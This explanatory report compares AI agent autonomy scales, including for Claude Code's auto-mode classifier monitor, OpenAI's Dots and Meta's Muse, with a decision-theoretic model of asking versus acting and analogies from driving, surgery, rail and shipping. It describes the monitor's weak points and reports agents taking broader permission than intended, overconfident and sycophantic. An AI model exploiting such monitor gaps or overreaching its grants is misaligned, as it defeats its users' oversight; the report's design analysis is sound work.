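Claude Code can get very different ratings on different scales. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, except for routine steps such as reading files and editing the project. It blocks actions that go beyond the request or look dangerous, such as releasing software to customers unasked.

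Zheng and colleagues place the most advanced coding agents at C4. The other ratings below come from applying each scale's definitions to the two modes.

| Scale | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | A.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues: capability | C4 | C4 |
| Zheng and colleagues: permission | A3 | A3 or A4 |
| Mirsky | L1 | L2 or L3 |
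| Osmani | Level 1 | Level 2 or 3 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grade stays the same because their definitions concern what a system *can* do, and changing a setting does not change how well the agent can program. If "can" meant "is allowed to", Manual mode would be closer to A.2.

The level on Feng and colleagues' scale rises by two because the user goes from constant involvement to occasional approval. Neither rating fits perfectly. In Manual mode the user approves nearly everything but is not an approver in their sense, because approvers deal only with obstacles and consequential actions. In auto mode the user can still change the mode or give new instructions partway through, which is more control than Level 4 requires.

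The permission rating may not change, because ExxonMobil's A3 covers both actions that a person approves and unapproved actions that someone can reverse. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's saved changes to a project as reversible. A3 and A4 differ in supervision. The same auto mode setting is at A3 while a programmer watches the work and at A4 if the programmer leaves it running overnight.

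On Mirsky's scale, an agent in Manual mode decides almost nothing about when to involve a person, because a fixed rule makes it stop. Auto mode is harder to place. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the software goes back to asking the user. These limits are also fixed, but whether they are reached depends on the classifier's judgement of each action. The agent could qualify for L3 if the classifier counts as part of it and its judgement is reliable.

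On Osmani's scale, an agent's level depends on the assignment. Repairing one fault is a Level 2 task, while working until a web page loads in under a second is a Level 3 goal. Describing an agent as "at Level 3" is therefore not very informative without the scale, the setting and the task.

### How far autonomy is a design decision

Feng and colleagues call autonomy "a deliberate design decision", separate from capability. This is clearly true of lowering autonomy, since a developer can make any agent stop before each step, however capable its model is. ExxonMobil restricted both of its agents this way.

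A company can also raise an agent's autonomy by changing a setting. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for most individual and team plans. The same model can still run in Manual mode, so the difference between the modes comes from design. However, Anthropic does not offer auto mode with some older models, such as Opus 4.5. The documentation gives no reason, but Anthropic may require a minimum level of capability.

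Capability becomes a limit when a level requires the agent to judge which actions matter. A Level 4 agent is supposed to involve its user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Suppose it is tidying a project and is about to delete a folder. The folder could be a temporary copy or the only copy of a year's results, and the delete command would be the same. An agent that cannot tell the difference might ask about every folder, which would keep its user much busier than an approver should be. Or it might never ask, and the user would become an observer without knowing it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard for an agent to determine reliably which actions are consequential, and they list this as an open question.

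Developers can reduce the need for judgement by writing rules. A rule that requires approval at every login screen works even with a weak model, but it covers only the situations its author thought of. Instructions in ordinary language are more flexible but less dependable. If a user tells Claude Code not to upload changes, its classifier treats this as a limit, but the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee write a rule instead.

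The classifier is a second model that offers another way to get good judgement. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That may be partly because manual review is weak. Users approve 97% of the requests they see, and Anthropic suggests that approving can become a habit.

Using a second model to check an agent's actions works only if that model is good enough at judging them. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an earlier Anthropic announcement, warned that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the user's systems. The classifier blocks some actions when it is uncertain, such as a command to delete a folder and its contents when the conversation does not show which folder is meant. This is sensible, but it makes the agent less autonomous than its setting suggests when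 information is missing.

An agent's capability therefore matters most to its autonomy at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 1 agent rarely has to decide when to ask the user, because it acts only when the user calls on it or approves, and a Level 5 agent never has to. At the levels in between, and especially at Level 4, the user can do other things only if the agent asks at the right moments.

This objection doesn't refute Feng and colleagues' definition, which concerns how an agent is designed to operate. An approver-level agent with poor judgement is still at Level 4, just as a Level 3 car that fails to request a takeover is still at Level 3. But the label would mislead someone who relied on it to decide when to stop watching the agent. If outside bodies certified an agent's maximum level, as Feng and colleagues propose, they would have to test both whether its settings allow it to ask and whether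 it asks in the right cases.

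## How agents choose subgoals, ask questions and act unasked

Two agents under the same supervision can have very different amounts to decide for themselves. A user who requires approval before any email goes out could write "send Priya the attached invoice" or "keep my clients happy". To follow the second instruction, the agent has to decide what the clients want, which of them need attention and when to write. Levels of autonomy mostly describe supervision, so delegated initiative must be described separately.

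### Five grants of initiative

The personal agents that OpenAI and Meta launched in September 2026 accept both kinds of instruction. OpenAI's Dots are part of ChatGPT and can browse the web, send email or make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan on 2 December. Meta's Muse does similar work and takes messages through its own app or WhatsApp.

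Instructions to such agents fall into five grants of initiative, according to what the principal leaves open.

| Grant | What the principal leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Only the details of a named action | Telling Claude Code to run a project's tests |
| Task | The steps to a defined result | Asking Muse to book a trip |
| Goal | The subgoals, and what counts as progress | Asking Muse for help with a year of exercise |
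| Standing mandate | When to act, and which events matter | Asking a dot to watch for flats within a budget |
| Freedom to propose | Which goals to pursue | Letting a dot look for ways to save money |

A task such as booking a trip has a recognisable end, but a goal may not. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives setting up a business as an example of the longer projects that Muse can take on. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent helps the user draw up a plan and then advances the work by itself, which can include filling in forms and negotiating for the user. Someone who asks it to sell a car for a good price may not have said where to advertise, how long to wait or what offer to refuse, so Muse has to decide these points or ask about them.

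An agent with a standing mandate must also decide when to act. If a user tells it to "watch my email and deal with what matters", it has to judge which messages matter and what dealing with them involves. The mandate has no natural end, and the right response to most messages is to do nothing, so the agent cannot assume, as it could with a task, that its user wants something done.

An agent that is free to propose goals can raise one the user never mentioned. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes a case from OpenAI's launch post in which a tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and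 sent it after he agreed.

It can be hard to tell a mandate from freedom to propose. OpenAI also advertises that a dot can catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. The dot would be acting on a mandate if the user had asked it to watch the household bills, but on its own initiative if the user had only connected an email account. Its activity could look the same in both cases, so users may give an agent more initiative than they realise when they connect an account.

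A dot can have a wide grant but little autonomy, as when it cannot send a refund request without approval. However, approval gives the owner less control when the grant is wide. The owner can reject a proposed request but never sees the opportunities that the dot passed over.

### The expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing

An agent that acts unasked has to guess what its user wants, and its designers have to decide how good the guess must be. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses decision theory to set that standard. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program for the Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. It then opened the calendar,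 asked the user or did nothing.

Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the user wants the action. Acting has one value if they want it and another, usually negative, if they don't. Its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

*p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unwanted)

The same formula gives the expected value of doing nothing and of asking. Each is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and Horvitz's rule is to choose the option whose line is highest at the current probability. The agent's behaviour changes where the lines cross.

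Suppose a correct unasked action is worth 10, a wrong one costs 40, and a question costs 2 whatever the answer. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the user says yes to a question, the agent goes ahead and earns the 10, for a total of 8. If the user says no, the agent has lost only the 2. The three expected values are then:

- Doing nothing: 0
- Asking: 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 2
- Acting: 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40

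Asking is better than doing nothing when 10*p* − 2 > 0, which means the probability *p* is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 50*p* − 40 > 10*p* − 2, which simplifies to *p* > 0.95. The agent should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act when it is above 0.95.

| Probability that the user wants the action | Doing nothing | Asking | Acting | Best choice |
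|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −35 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −15 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0 | 7.9 | 9.5 | Act |

If the agent couldn't ask, it should act when *p* is above 0.8, where 50*p* − 40 is positive. If it can ask, it should do so instead of acting when *p* is between 0.8 and 0.95. At 0.9, acting would still do more good than harm on average, but asking is better because it removes the one-in-ten chance of losing 40.

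The values depend on the situation as well as the action. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window bothers users more when they are concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. A larger screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of it. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. LookOut let users state their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

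### How the cost of an error changes the thresholds

If a correct action is worth *b*, a wrong one −*c* and a question −*q*, the agent should start asking when the probability that the action is correct reaches *q*/*b* and stop asking when it reaches 1 − *q*/*c*. With *b* at 10 and *q* at 2, increasing *c* raises the upper threshold but leaves the lower one at 0.2.

| Cost of a wrong action | Range in which the agent should ask |
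|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | None |
| 10 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 40 | 0.2 to 0.95 |
| 400 | 0.2 to 0.995 |

The lower threshold stays at 0.2 however harmful a wrong action would be, because an agent that asks first never takes it. A larger penalty for interrupting narrows the range from both ends. If that penalty is 5 instead of 2, and the penalty for a wrong action is still 40, the agent should ask only between 0.5 and 0.875. If the interruption penalty is 8, the agent should never ask.

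The top row of the table helps to explain how Dots work in the background. Reynar reports that when a user is not working with their dot, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools. Preparing an unwanted invoice wastes some computing and a moment of the user's attention, so asking permission first would be pointless. Sending an invoice to the wrong client is a much more serious mistake. A dot can therefore do most of the work on a guess and ask only at the end, when the user can see exactly what they are approving. Reading does harm, though, if the agent opens something private that its user did not expect it to look at, such as a medical letter.

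Both companies use fixed rules for many of the high-stakes cases. Meta says Muse checks with its user before sending an email or making a purchase. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots also ask before sensitive actions. Such rules ignore *p*, so they produce unnecessary questions when the user's wishes are obvious. In the worked case, asking at a probability of 0.99 is worth 1.6 less than acting, which is a small loss if the agent's estimate of 0.99 might be badly wrong.

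### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

The rule requires the agent's probabilities to be *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often it turns out to be right. If a calibrated agent gives each of a thousand actions a probability of 0.97, users want about 970 of them. Suppose an overconfident agent reports 0.97 when users want only 80% of the actions. It estimates that acting is worth 8.5 points and asking 7.7, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 0 points on average and asking 6, so the agent does 6 points worse per action than if it had asked, when it expected to do 0.8 better.

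Underconfidence does less damage near the upper threshold. An agent that reports a probability of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.99 asks an unnecessary question and loses 1.6. In this example, the loss from an unnecessary question is at most 2, while the loss from a wrong action is 40. Designers who doubt an agent's probabilities therefore have good reason to make it ask more often than it would under the rule.

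They have grounds for doubt. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites several studies showing that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they have their facts wrong. LookOut had an easier job because it only estimated the probability that its user wanted one kind of help. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from what its user did after reading each message. A personal agent that does things as different as canceling a subscription and planning a party has much less of a record for any one kind of action.

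Calibration alone is not enough, because a calibrated agent may still be unable to tell which actions users want. Suppose an agent handles incoming messages and gives every proposed reply a 0.9 probability of being wanted, and users do want exactly 90% of the replies. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but it asks about every message, for an average value of 7. An agent that could tell the wanted replies from the unwanted ones would never ask and would average 9.

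The agents in *Agents of Chaos* seem to have had this second problem, since they asked often but not in the right cases. Changing the threshold for acting would not have fixed it, because a higher one would have produced more trivial questions and a lower one would have let the agents take more of the serious actions without asking.

The worked case also assumes that users answer correctly. If they approve half of the unwanted actions out of habit, a question prevents only half of the errors, and its expected value falls to 30*p* − 22. Asking is then worthwhile only for values of *p* between about 0.73 and 0.9. Below 0.73 the agent should do nothing, because the user's approval is too weak a safeguard. Above 0.9 it might as well act without asking. An agent therefore cannot make up for inattentive answers by asking more questions.

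### Underspecified instructions and implied limits

LookOut had to infer whether its user had a goal. When an agent has been given a task or a goal, what the user wants is already roughly clear, and the uncertainty is more often about whether they would accept a particular way of getting it. The probability in Horvitz's rule therefore has to apply to each consequential step. For example, a user who asks Muse to lower a phone bill may not want to sign a two-year contract to do it.

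An agent can look up some of the information an instruction leaves out, but some has to come from the user. If the user hasn't said which phone company they use, the agent can check an old bill. If they haven't said whether they care more about price or coverage, the agent may find hints in past messages, but only the user can say for certain. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about tasks whose success is a matter of preference. Designing an attractive logo typically takes several rounds of human feedback, while a fixed agreement can govern a task with an objective result.

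A lack of authority is a different kind of gap. An agent might learn from past contracts that its user usually signs for two years, but this doesn't entitle it to sign for them. Most instructions have *implied limits* of this kind, which the principal would insist on if asked but didn't think to state. Someone who says "clear out my inbox" probably expects the agent to keep unread messages from a lawyer. An agent that assumes it may do anything not forbidden will break such limits while following the instruction literally. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving broader permission than anyone intended.

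Settings can make some implied limits explicit. Muse users choose whether the agent may only read their email or also send it. Users of Dots set goals and define what the agent can do alone, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Agents that businesses build in ChatGPT are set by default to "Always ask" before changing data in a connected app. Builders can change this to "Never ask" for some apps or set approval rules for particular actions.

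Such settings sort actions by type, but implied limits often depend on content. Permission to send email, for example, covers both a lunch invitation and a resignation letter. Muse adds a second check on each action, much as Claude Code does in auto mode. A separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed.

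Long tasks make the limits harder to keep. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the probability that the user wants any given step is 0.97. Every step clears the 0.95 threshold, so the agent would carry out all ten without asking. If the steps are independent, there is a 26% chance that the user objects to at least one of them.

A better approach is to show the user the whole plan first and let them strike out steps. With the values from the worked case, acting on all ten steps unasked is worth 85, and asking about each one separately is worth 77. Asking once about the whole plan is worth 95, provided the user reads the plan carefully and the question is no more of a burden than a question about one step. Even at five times that burden, asking once would still be slightly better than acting unasked. This works only for steps the agent can foresee. If a shop is closed or a price has changed,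 the agent has to improvise steps that the user has not approved.

### Passing authority to subagents

An agent may also hand part of its work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from splitting a task into parts, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility for the result. They include cases where an AI system delegates to a person, such as when ride-hailing software allocates trips to drivers.

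A subagent usually knows less than the agent above it about what the principal wants. Suppose a host asks a personal agent to plan a dinner and tells it that one guest is allergic to nuts. If the agent then asks a subagent to buy the ingredients for a recipe without mentioning the allergy, the subagent could follow its instructions exactly and still put the guest in danger, even though no single step looks suspicious.

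Tomašev and colleagues explain the danger with the *zone of indifference*, a concept from the study of organisations. It is the range of orders that people carry out uncritically once they accept an authority. Current AI models have a wide zone, since they generally comply with any request that does not clearly break a rule from their training or their system's instructions. Each agent in a long chain can therefore pass on a slightly mistaken request because no rule forbids it. Tomašev and colleagues propose building agents that stop when a request is permitted but ambiguous in context, then challenge the sender or ask a person to verify it.

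This remedy requires an agent to judge well when to stop, and the same paper's evidence on overconfidence gives reason to doubt that it will. A subagent's question also goes first to the agent above it, which may not know the answer and may supply a plausible guess instead of consulting the principal. Tomašev and colleagues add that a subagent might not object at all, because models tend to agree with whoever instructs them. They compare this to the *authority gradient* in aviation, where a large difference in rank or experience can keep a junior crew member from speaking up. The difference can also cause errors when a more capable agent wrongly assumes that a subagent can manage a job.

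Designers can limit what a mistaken subagent can do. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for tasks with irreversible effects. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets out several ways for an agent to pass on less authority than it holds. The agent can restrict a subagent to certain resources, a period of time, or certain conditions, such as the data being from the EU. It can also require several principals to approve, or cap how many times agents may pass the authority further down the chain.

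*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes enforcing such limits with a digital credential that cannot be forged. The credential names the person who grants the authority and the one agent that may use it. It expires at a set time, and the person can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. Revoking it prevents further actions but does not recall an email that the agent has already sent.

*Overlaying Governance* focuses on access to resources because access is easier to restrict than the full range of an agent's actions. But a principal cannot express everything it wants through limits on access. A spending cap of £80 would stop the shopping subagent from overspending but not from buying nuts, so the agent that delegates the shopping must also tell the subagent about the allergy.

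## Vehicles, other machines and general-purpose agents compared

How much a system does without supervision is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The worst an unsupervised Go program can do is lose, while a surgical robot that waits for approval before every cut can still kill a patient. To describe such differences, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The four ratings form a system's *agentic profile*.

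### Efficacy

*Efficacy* is a system's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. An AI financial adviser that only recommends trades has less efficacy than one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars, even if both use the same model.

The rating depends partly on how much the system can change. Constrained effects are small, local and temporary, intermediate effects are substantial and lasting, and comprehensive effects approach full control. The rating also depends on where the changes happen. A *simulated* environment is a closed space, such as a game, that someone can often reset. In a *mediated* environment, the system affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and decide whether to act. In a *physical* environment, the system acts directly on material things.

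| Environment | No impact (observes only) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If a system does more than observe, its rating is its degree of impact (1, 2 or 3), plus 1 if the environment is mediated or 2 if it is physical. This gives some oddly matched systems the same rating. A robot vacuum, which has small physical effects, is rated E.3, the same as a chatbot that substantially changes what its users decide about their health.

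Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the values only as a starting point and suggest adding the speed, scale or reversibility of actions. Scale seems the most serious omission. They write that an agent's efficacy rises dramatically when a company builds it into a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the matrix does not include the number of users.

They also suggest measuring impact by *empowerment*, which is how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Empowerment runs from 0 for a system that can only observe to 1 for one with complete influence, and the boundaries between the three degrees are at about 0.33 and 0.67. This measure would make the columns of the matrix more precise but not the rows, because a program can have great influence over a game that affects nobody.

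### Goal complexity and generality

*Goal complexity* is how intricate a goal the system can pursue. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which gets harder with a longer route, more choices at the junctions and steps that have to happen in parallel. Switching off a light is a simple goal, and choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is a complex one. A goal also becomes more complex if the system has to balance several aims, or achieve one thing while preventing another. *Generality* is the range of tasks and subjects in which the system works well.

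| Rating | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pursues no goal | Performs no task |
| 1 | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a set of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
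| 4 | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Works in most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified ones | Performs every human cognitive task |

Both scales rate capability. Goal complexity is therefore different from delegated initiative, which depends on how much the principal leaves the agent to decide. A model that could plan a company's expansion has almost no delegated initiative when its user only asks it to run a test.

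Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to use the ratings for different purposes. Efficacy indicates how much harm is possible, and so how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check the system's work. An evaluator can compare a summary with one a person wrote, but may be unable to judge a long plan with many trade-offs. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough.

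### Four profiles from 2025

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems: the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control, and a Waymo robotaxi.

| Scale | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
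| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

The two language models are long out of date, so their profiles mainly serve to illustrate the method. Waymo has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four but is less general than either chatbot because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 could influence the world only through its readers, while Claude could also act through other software. A profile describes a particular deployment, since giving the same model new tools, a longer memory or a different environment can change several ratings.

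Some of the ratings are open to dispute. AlphaGo is rated A.3, the grade for systems that need a person's input on critical decisions, but it chooses every move itself. People only start and end the games, deal with technical faults and make sure that it follows tournament procedure. A.4, which covers systems that do everything alone in certain circumstances, seems a better fit. AlphaGo would then have the same autonomy as a robotaxi, which is reasonable because a system can be autonomous without being dangerous.

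Waymo's GC.4 rating is doubtful for a different reason. The car does a complex task, balancing safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route, avoids obstacles and obeys traffic rules. But its engineers chose those subgoals before the trip began, whereas Claude, which is also rated GC.4, has to work out new subgoals for each request. The shared rating does not reflect this difference, which matters most for delegated initiative.

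Claude's E.3 rating reveals a gap in the matrix, which probably needs a separate row for direct digital action. In a mediated environment, a system affects the world only through a person. Claude can send a command to another company's software without a person in between, but no part of that action takes place in a physical environment as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it. They describe Claude as acting mainly through a mediated environment, with some ability to act more directly.

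### Rating an agent from late 2026

OpenAI's Dots, the personal agents in ChatGPT, are a better test of whether the scales suit current systems. The ratings below are based on the definitions and are for a dot that asks before taking sensitive actions.

| | Rating | Reason | Case for another rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | Does most of its work alone but needs approval for critical steps | A.4 if the user lets it complete some kinds of task alone |
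| Efficacy | E.3 | Can cause lasting changes, but a person decides on the serious ones | E.4 if it can spend money or send messages without approval |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | Plans and sequences many subgoals | GC.5, because it interprets loose instructions and proposes goals |
| Generality | G.4 | Handles office work, programming, research and household paperwork, among much else | G.3, depending on how one counts domains |

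The efficacy rating is the least certain. Turning off the approval requirement would raise it, because a person would no longer decide whether the dot's plans take effect. The same change would also raise the autonomy rating. The definition of a mediated environment therefore makes the efficacy scale depend on human supervision, when it should be independent of it.

A dot has two of the abilities that define GC.5, but in OpenAI's own examples it is some way short of generating goals without limit, which GC.5 also requires. The goals in those examples are modest, such as claiming a refund or sending a forgotten invoice, and they all serve aims that the user plainly already has.

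The result is A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.4, only one point from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profile. A dot can run in the background for weeks and manage much longer tasks, so the similarity suggests the grades are too coarse to show progress within a band. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a finer measure of goal complexity, the time a person would need for the tasks a system can complete.

### How a robotaxi differs from a software agent

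Agentic profiles also leave out several differences that affect how people can supervise a system and limit its mistakes. Some of these depend more on the task than on the machine.

A robotaxi passenger gives the car a destination, and anyone can tell whether the car has reached it. The user of a personal agent may ask only for a good price for an old car and leave the agent to decide what counts as good. An agent's goal can be as definite as a destination when the task is narrow, such as making a failing software test pass. Driving also involves vague aims, since passengers don't specify how much comfort they would give up for a faster trip. But a robotaxi company can settle that trade-off once for millions of similar trips, while a general-purpose agent faces new trade-offs in almost every task.

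Carmakers declare an operational design domain for each feature, but general-purpose agents rarely have an equivalent, partly because the conditions that make them fail are harder to detect. A car can measure rain, check its speed and find its position on a map. An agent is more likely to fail because an instruction is ambiguous or a web page contains false information, and it has no sensor for either. Its user can still restrict it to certain accounts, folders or sums of money, and ordinary software can enforce those limits, but the agent may still act incompetently within them. A company comes closer to declaring a domain when it gives an agent one well-understood job, as ExxonMobil did with the agent that repairs gaps in drilling data.

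Driving errors cause harm quickly. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres every second, so it can hit someone before a supervisor has understood what is wrong. An invoice with the wrong total may wait for days before anyone pays it, but the delay helps only if someone checks the invoice. Software can also cause harm quickly, as when an agent deletes thousands of files in less time than its user needs to read the command. Slow harm is easier to miss than a collision, and a wrong figure in a database can spread into other records and reports for months.

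Reversibility is better judged for each action than for a whole class of machine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Waymo's actions as having little or no reversibility. This is true of crashes, because injuries cannot be undone, but not of most mistakes on the road, such as a missed turn that delays the trip by a few minutes. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, but some actions by software agents are as final as a crash. An agent cannot take back a published password or a confidential email, and it may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

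Stopping is often the hardest of these problems for a software agent. A car in trouble can usually reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over. But suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records into a new format, a process called *database migration*, and stops halfway. The old software cannot read the records that have moved, and the new software cannot read the rest. Orders fail until someone finishes or reverses the migration. An emergency off switch is therefore a limited safeguard, because pressing it at the wrong moment could cause this kind of failure.

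Engineers can create a safe stopping point for some of this work. Many databases support *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all, so an interruption leaves the records as they were. A transaction within one database does not help an agent that has booked a flight, failed to find a hotel and already told the user's colleagues the dates, because the airline's system and the colleagues' inboxes have no shared way to undo the changes. Stopping can cause problems for vehicles too, since a car that stops in a tunnel or in front of a fire station is stable but may endanger other people.

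Driving also has a rough standard of human competence. J3016 describes Level 5 in terms of the roads a typically skilled driver could manage, and most countries test drivers before they may drive alone. A general-purpose agent does too many things for one such standard. Some of its tasks have their own, since a competent bookkeeper is a reasonable model for bookkeeping, but no human job provides a standard for watching all of a person's accounts day and night for chances to help. Even the driving standard is less clear than it looks, because the average includes tired and drunk drivers, and a car that matched it might still disappoint its passengers.

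### Surgery and rail

Engineers and regulators have graded several other kinds of machine, and each field counts something different.

| Field | What the categories count | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | How much of the operation the robot performs and plans | The surgeon, except at the top level |
| Rail | Which jobs staff still do, and whether they are on the train | The driver, an attendant, or the system with help from a control room |
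| Shipping | Whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether anyone is on board | The ship's systems, with crew or remote operators ready to take over |
| Weapons | Whether the machine selects and attacks targets without an operator | The operator, or the weapon by breaking off the attack |

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed the best-known scale for surgical robots in 2017, with six levels modelled on those for cars. At Level 0 the robot only reproduces the surgeon's movements, and at Level 1 it also guides or steadies them. At Level 2 it performs a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches. At Level 3 it proposes plans for the surgeon to choose from, and at Level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. At Level 5 it performs the entire operation alone.

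The surgical levels depend more on planning than SAE's do. A car can reach Level 4 without helping to choose where it goes, but a surgical robot moves from Level 2 to Level 3 by helping to decide how to treat the patient. Surgery also shows that stopping a machine doesn't always make the situation safe. If a robot freezes during an operation, the patient is still open on the table, and someone has to finish the operation.

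*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shorter scale than the one Yang and colleagues designed for robots. It covers medical software agents that work mainly with scans, and it draws on driving and surgical robotics. At Level 1 the agent makes suggestions, and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2 it divides up a task and uses specialised tools, but a clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them. At Level 3 it handles the whole process, from checking image quality to scheduling the patient's next appointment, and refers exceptional cases to a person.

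Zhu and colleagues find that no current system fully reaches Level 3, which they call "fully autonomous" although a clinician still handles the exceptions. If a patient's safety depended on the clinician answering in time, the agent would be closer to a Level 3 car than to a Level 4 one.

Urban railways have used *grades of automation* since long before robotaxis existed. The international standard IEC 62290 defines these grades. In grade 1 a driver operates the train while a protection system enforces signals and speed limits. In grade 2 the system moves the train between stations, but the driver watches the track and usually works the doors. Grade 3 replaces the driver with an attendant, who may be anywhere on the train and takes over in an emergency. In grade 4 the train needs no staff on board.

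In normal service, the system drives the train at both grade 3 and grade 4. The grades differ in who deals with a jammed door or a sick passenger, and SAE's dynamic driving task includes neither job. Comparing a grade 4 train with a Level 4 car by number alone would miss this difference.

Trains also have an unusually good fallback, which is to brake to a halt. This is normally safe because the signalling system keeps other trains out of the same stretch of track. Much of the safety of an automated train therefore comes from the track, the signals and the control room, so a train with modest software can run without a driver.

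### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, first sorted autonomous ships into four degrees so that it could review its treaties. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* gives the definitions:

1. Seafarers on board operate the ship, with some automated processes and computer support for their decisions.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board who can take over.
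3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The IMO's degrees of ship autonomy reflect both where the people are and who makes the decisions. A ship at degree three could be a remote-controlled vessel that can do almost nothing on its own, so it is not necessarily more autonomous than a heavily automated ship at degree one. When its safety committee endorsed the degrees, the IMO described them as non-hierarchical and noted that a ship might operate at more than one degree during a single voyage.

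In May 2026 the IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which uses *modes of operation* instead of a single rating for the ship. The IMO's committee agreed on this term in June 2023, according to IACS (2026), the association of societies that set technical standards for ships. A mode specifies whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether anyone is on board. A ship might navigate by itself at sea while people ashore run its engines, then change modes as it approaches a harbour.

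The code also divides control into acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying them out, which are the four functions in Parasuraman and colleagues' model. A ship's designers must identify which person or program performs each function, who supervises it and where they are. This takes more work than assigning a level, but it provides most of the information that a level omits.

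The code treats failure in more detail than SAE does, because a ship's systems can fail separately. Each autonomous system has its own operational design domain, and the ship as a whole has an *operational envelope*, a description of what it can do and under what limits. If one system leaves its domain but the ship can continue within its envelope, the ship is in a *degraded state*. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a *fallback state* that its designers have planned and tested. If the fallback also fails, the crew or operators turn to contingency plans.

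Depending on the risks, a ship may need several independent fallback states. Dropping anchor might be sensible in a shallow bay but is no use in mid-ocean. Under the code, a ship that has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state is in an *unsafe state*. A half-finished database migration is in much the same condition, and designers of software agents could likewise plan a fallback for each stage of a job before it starts.

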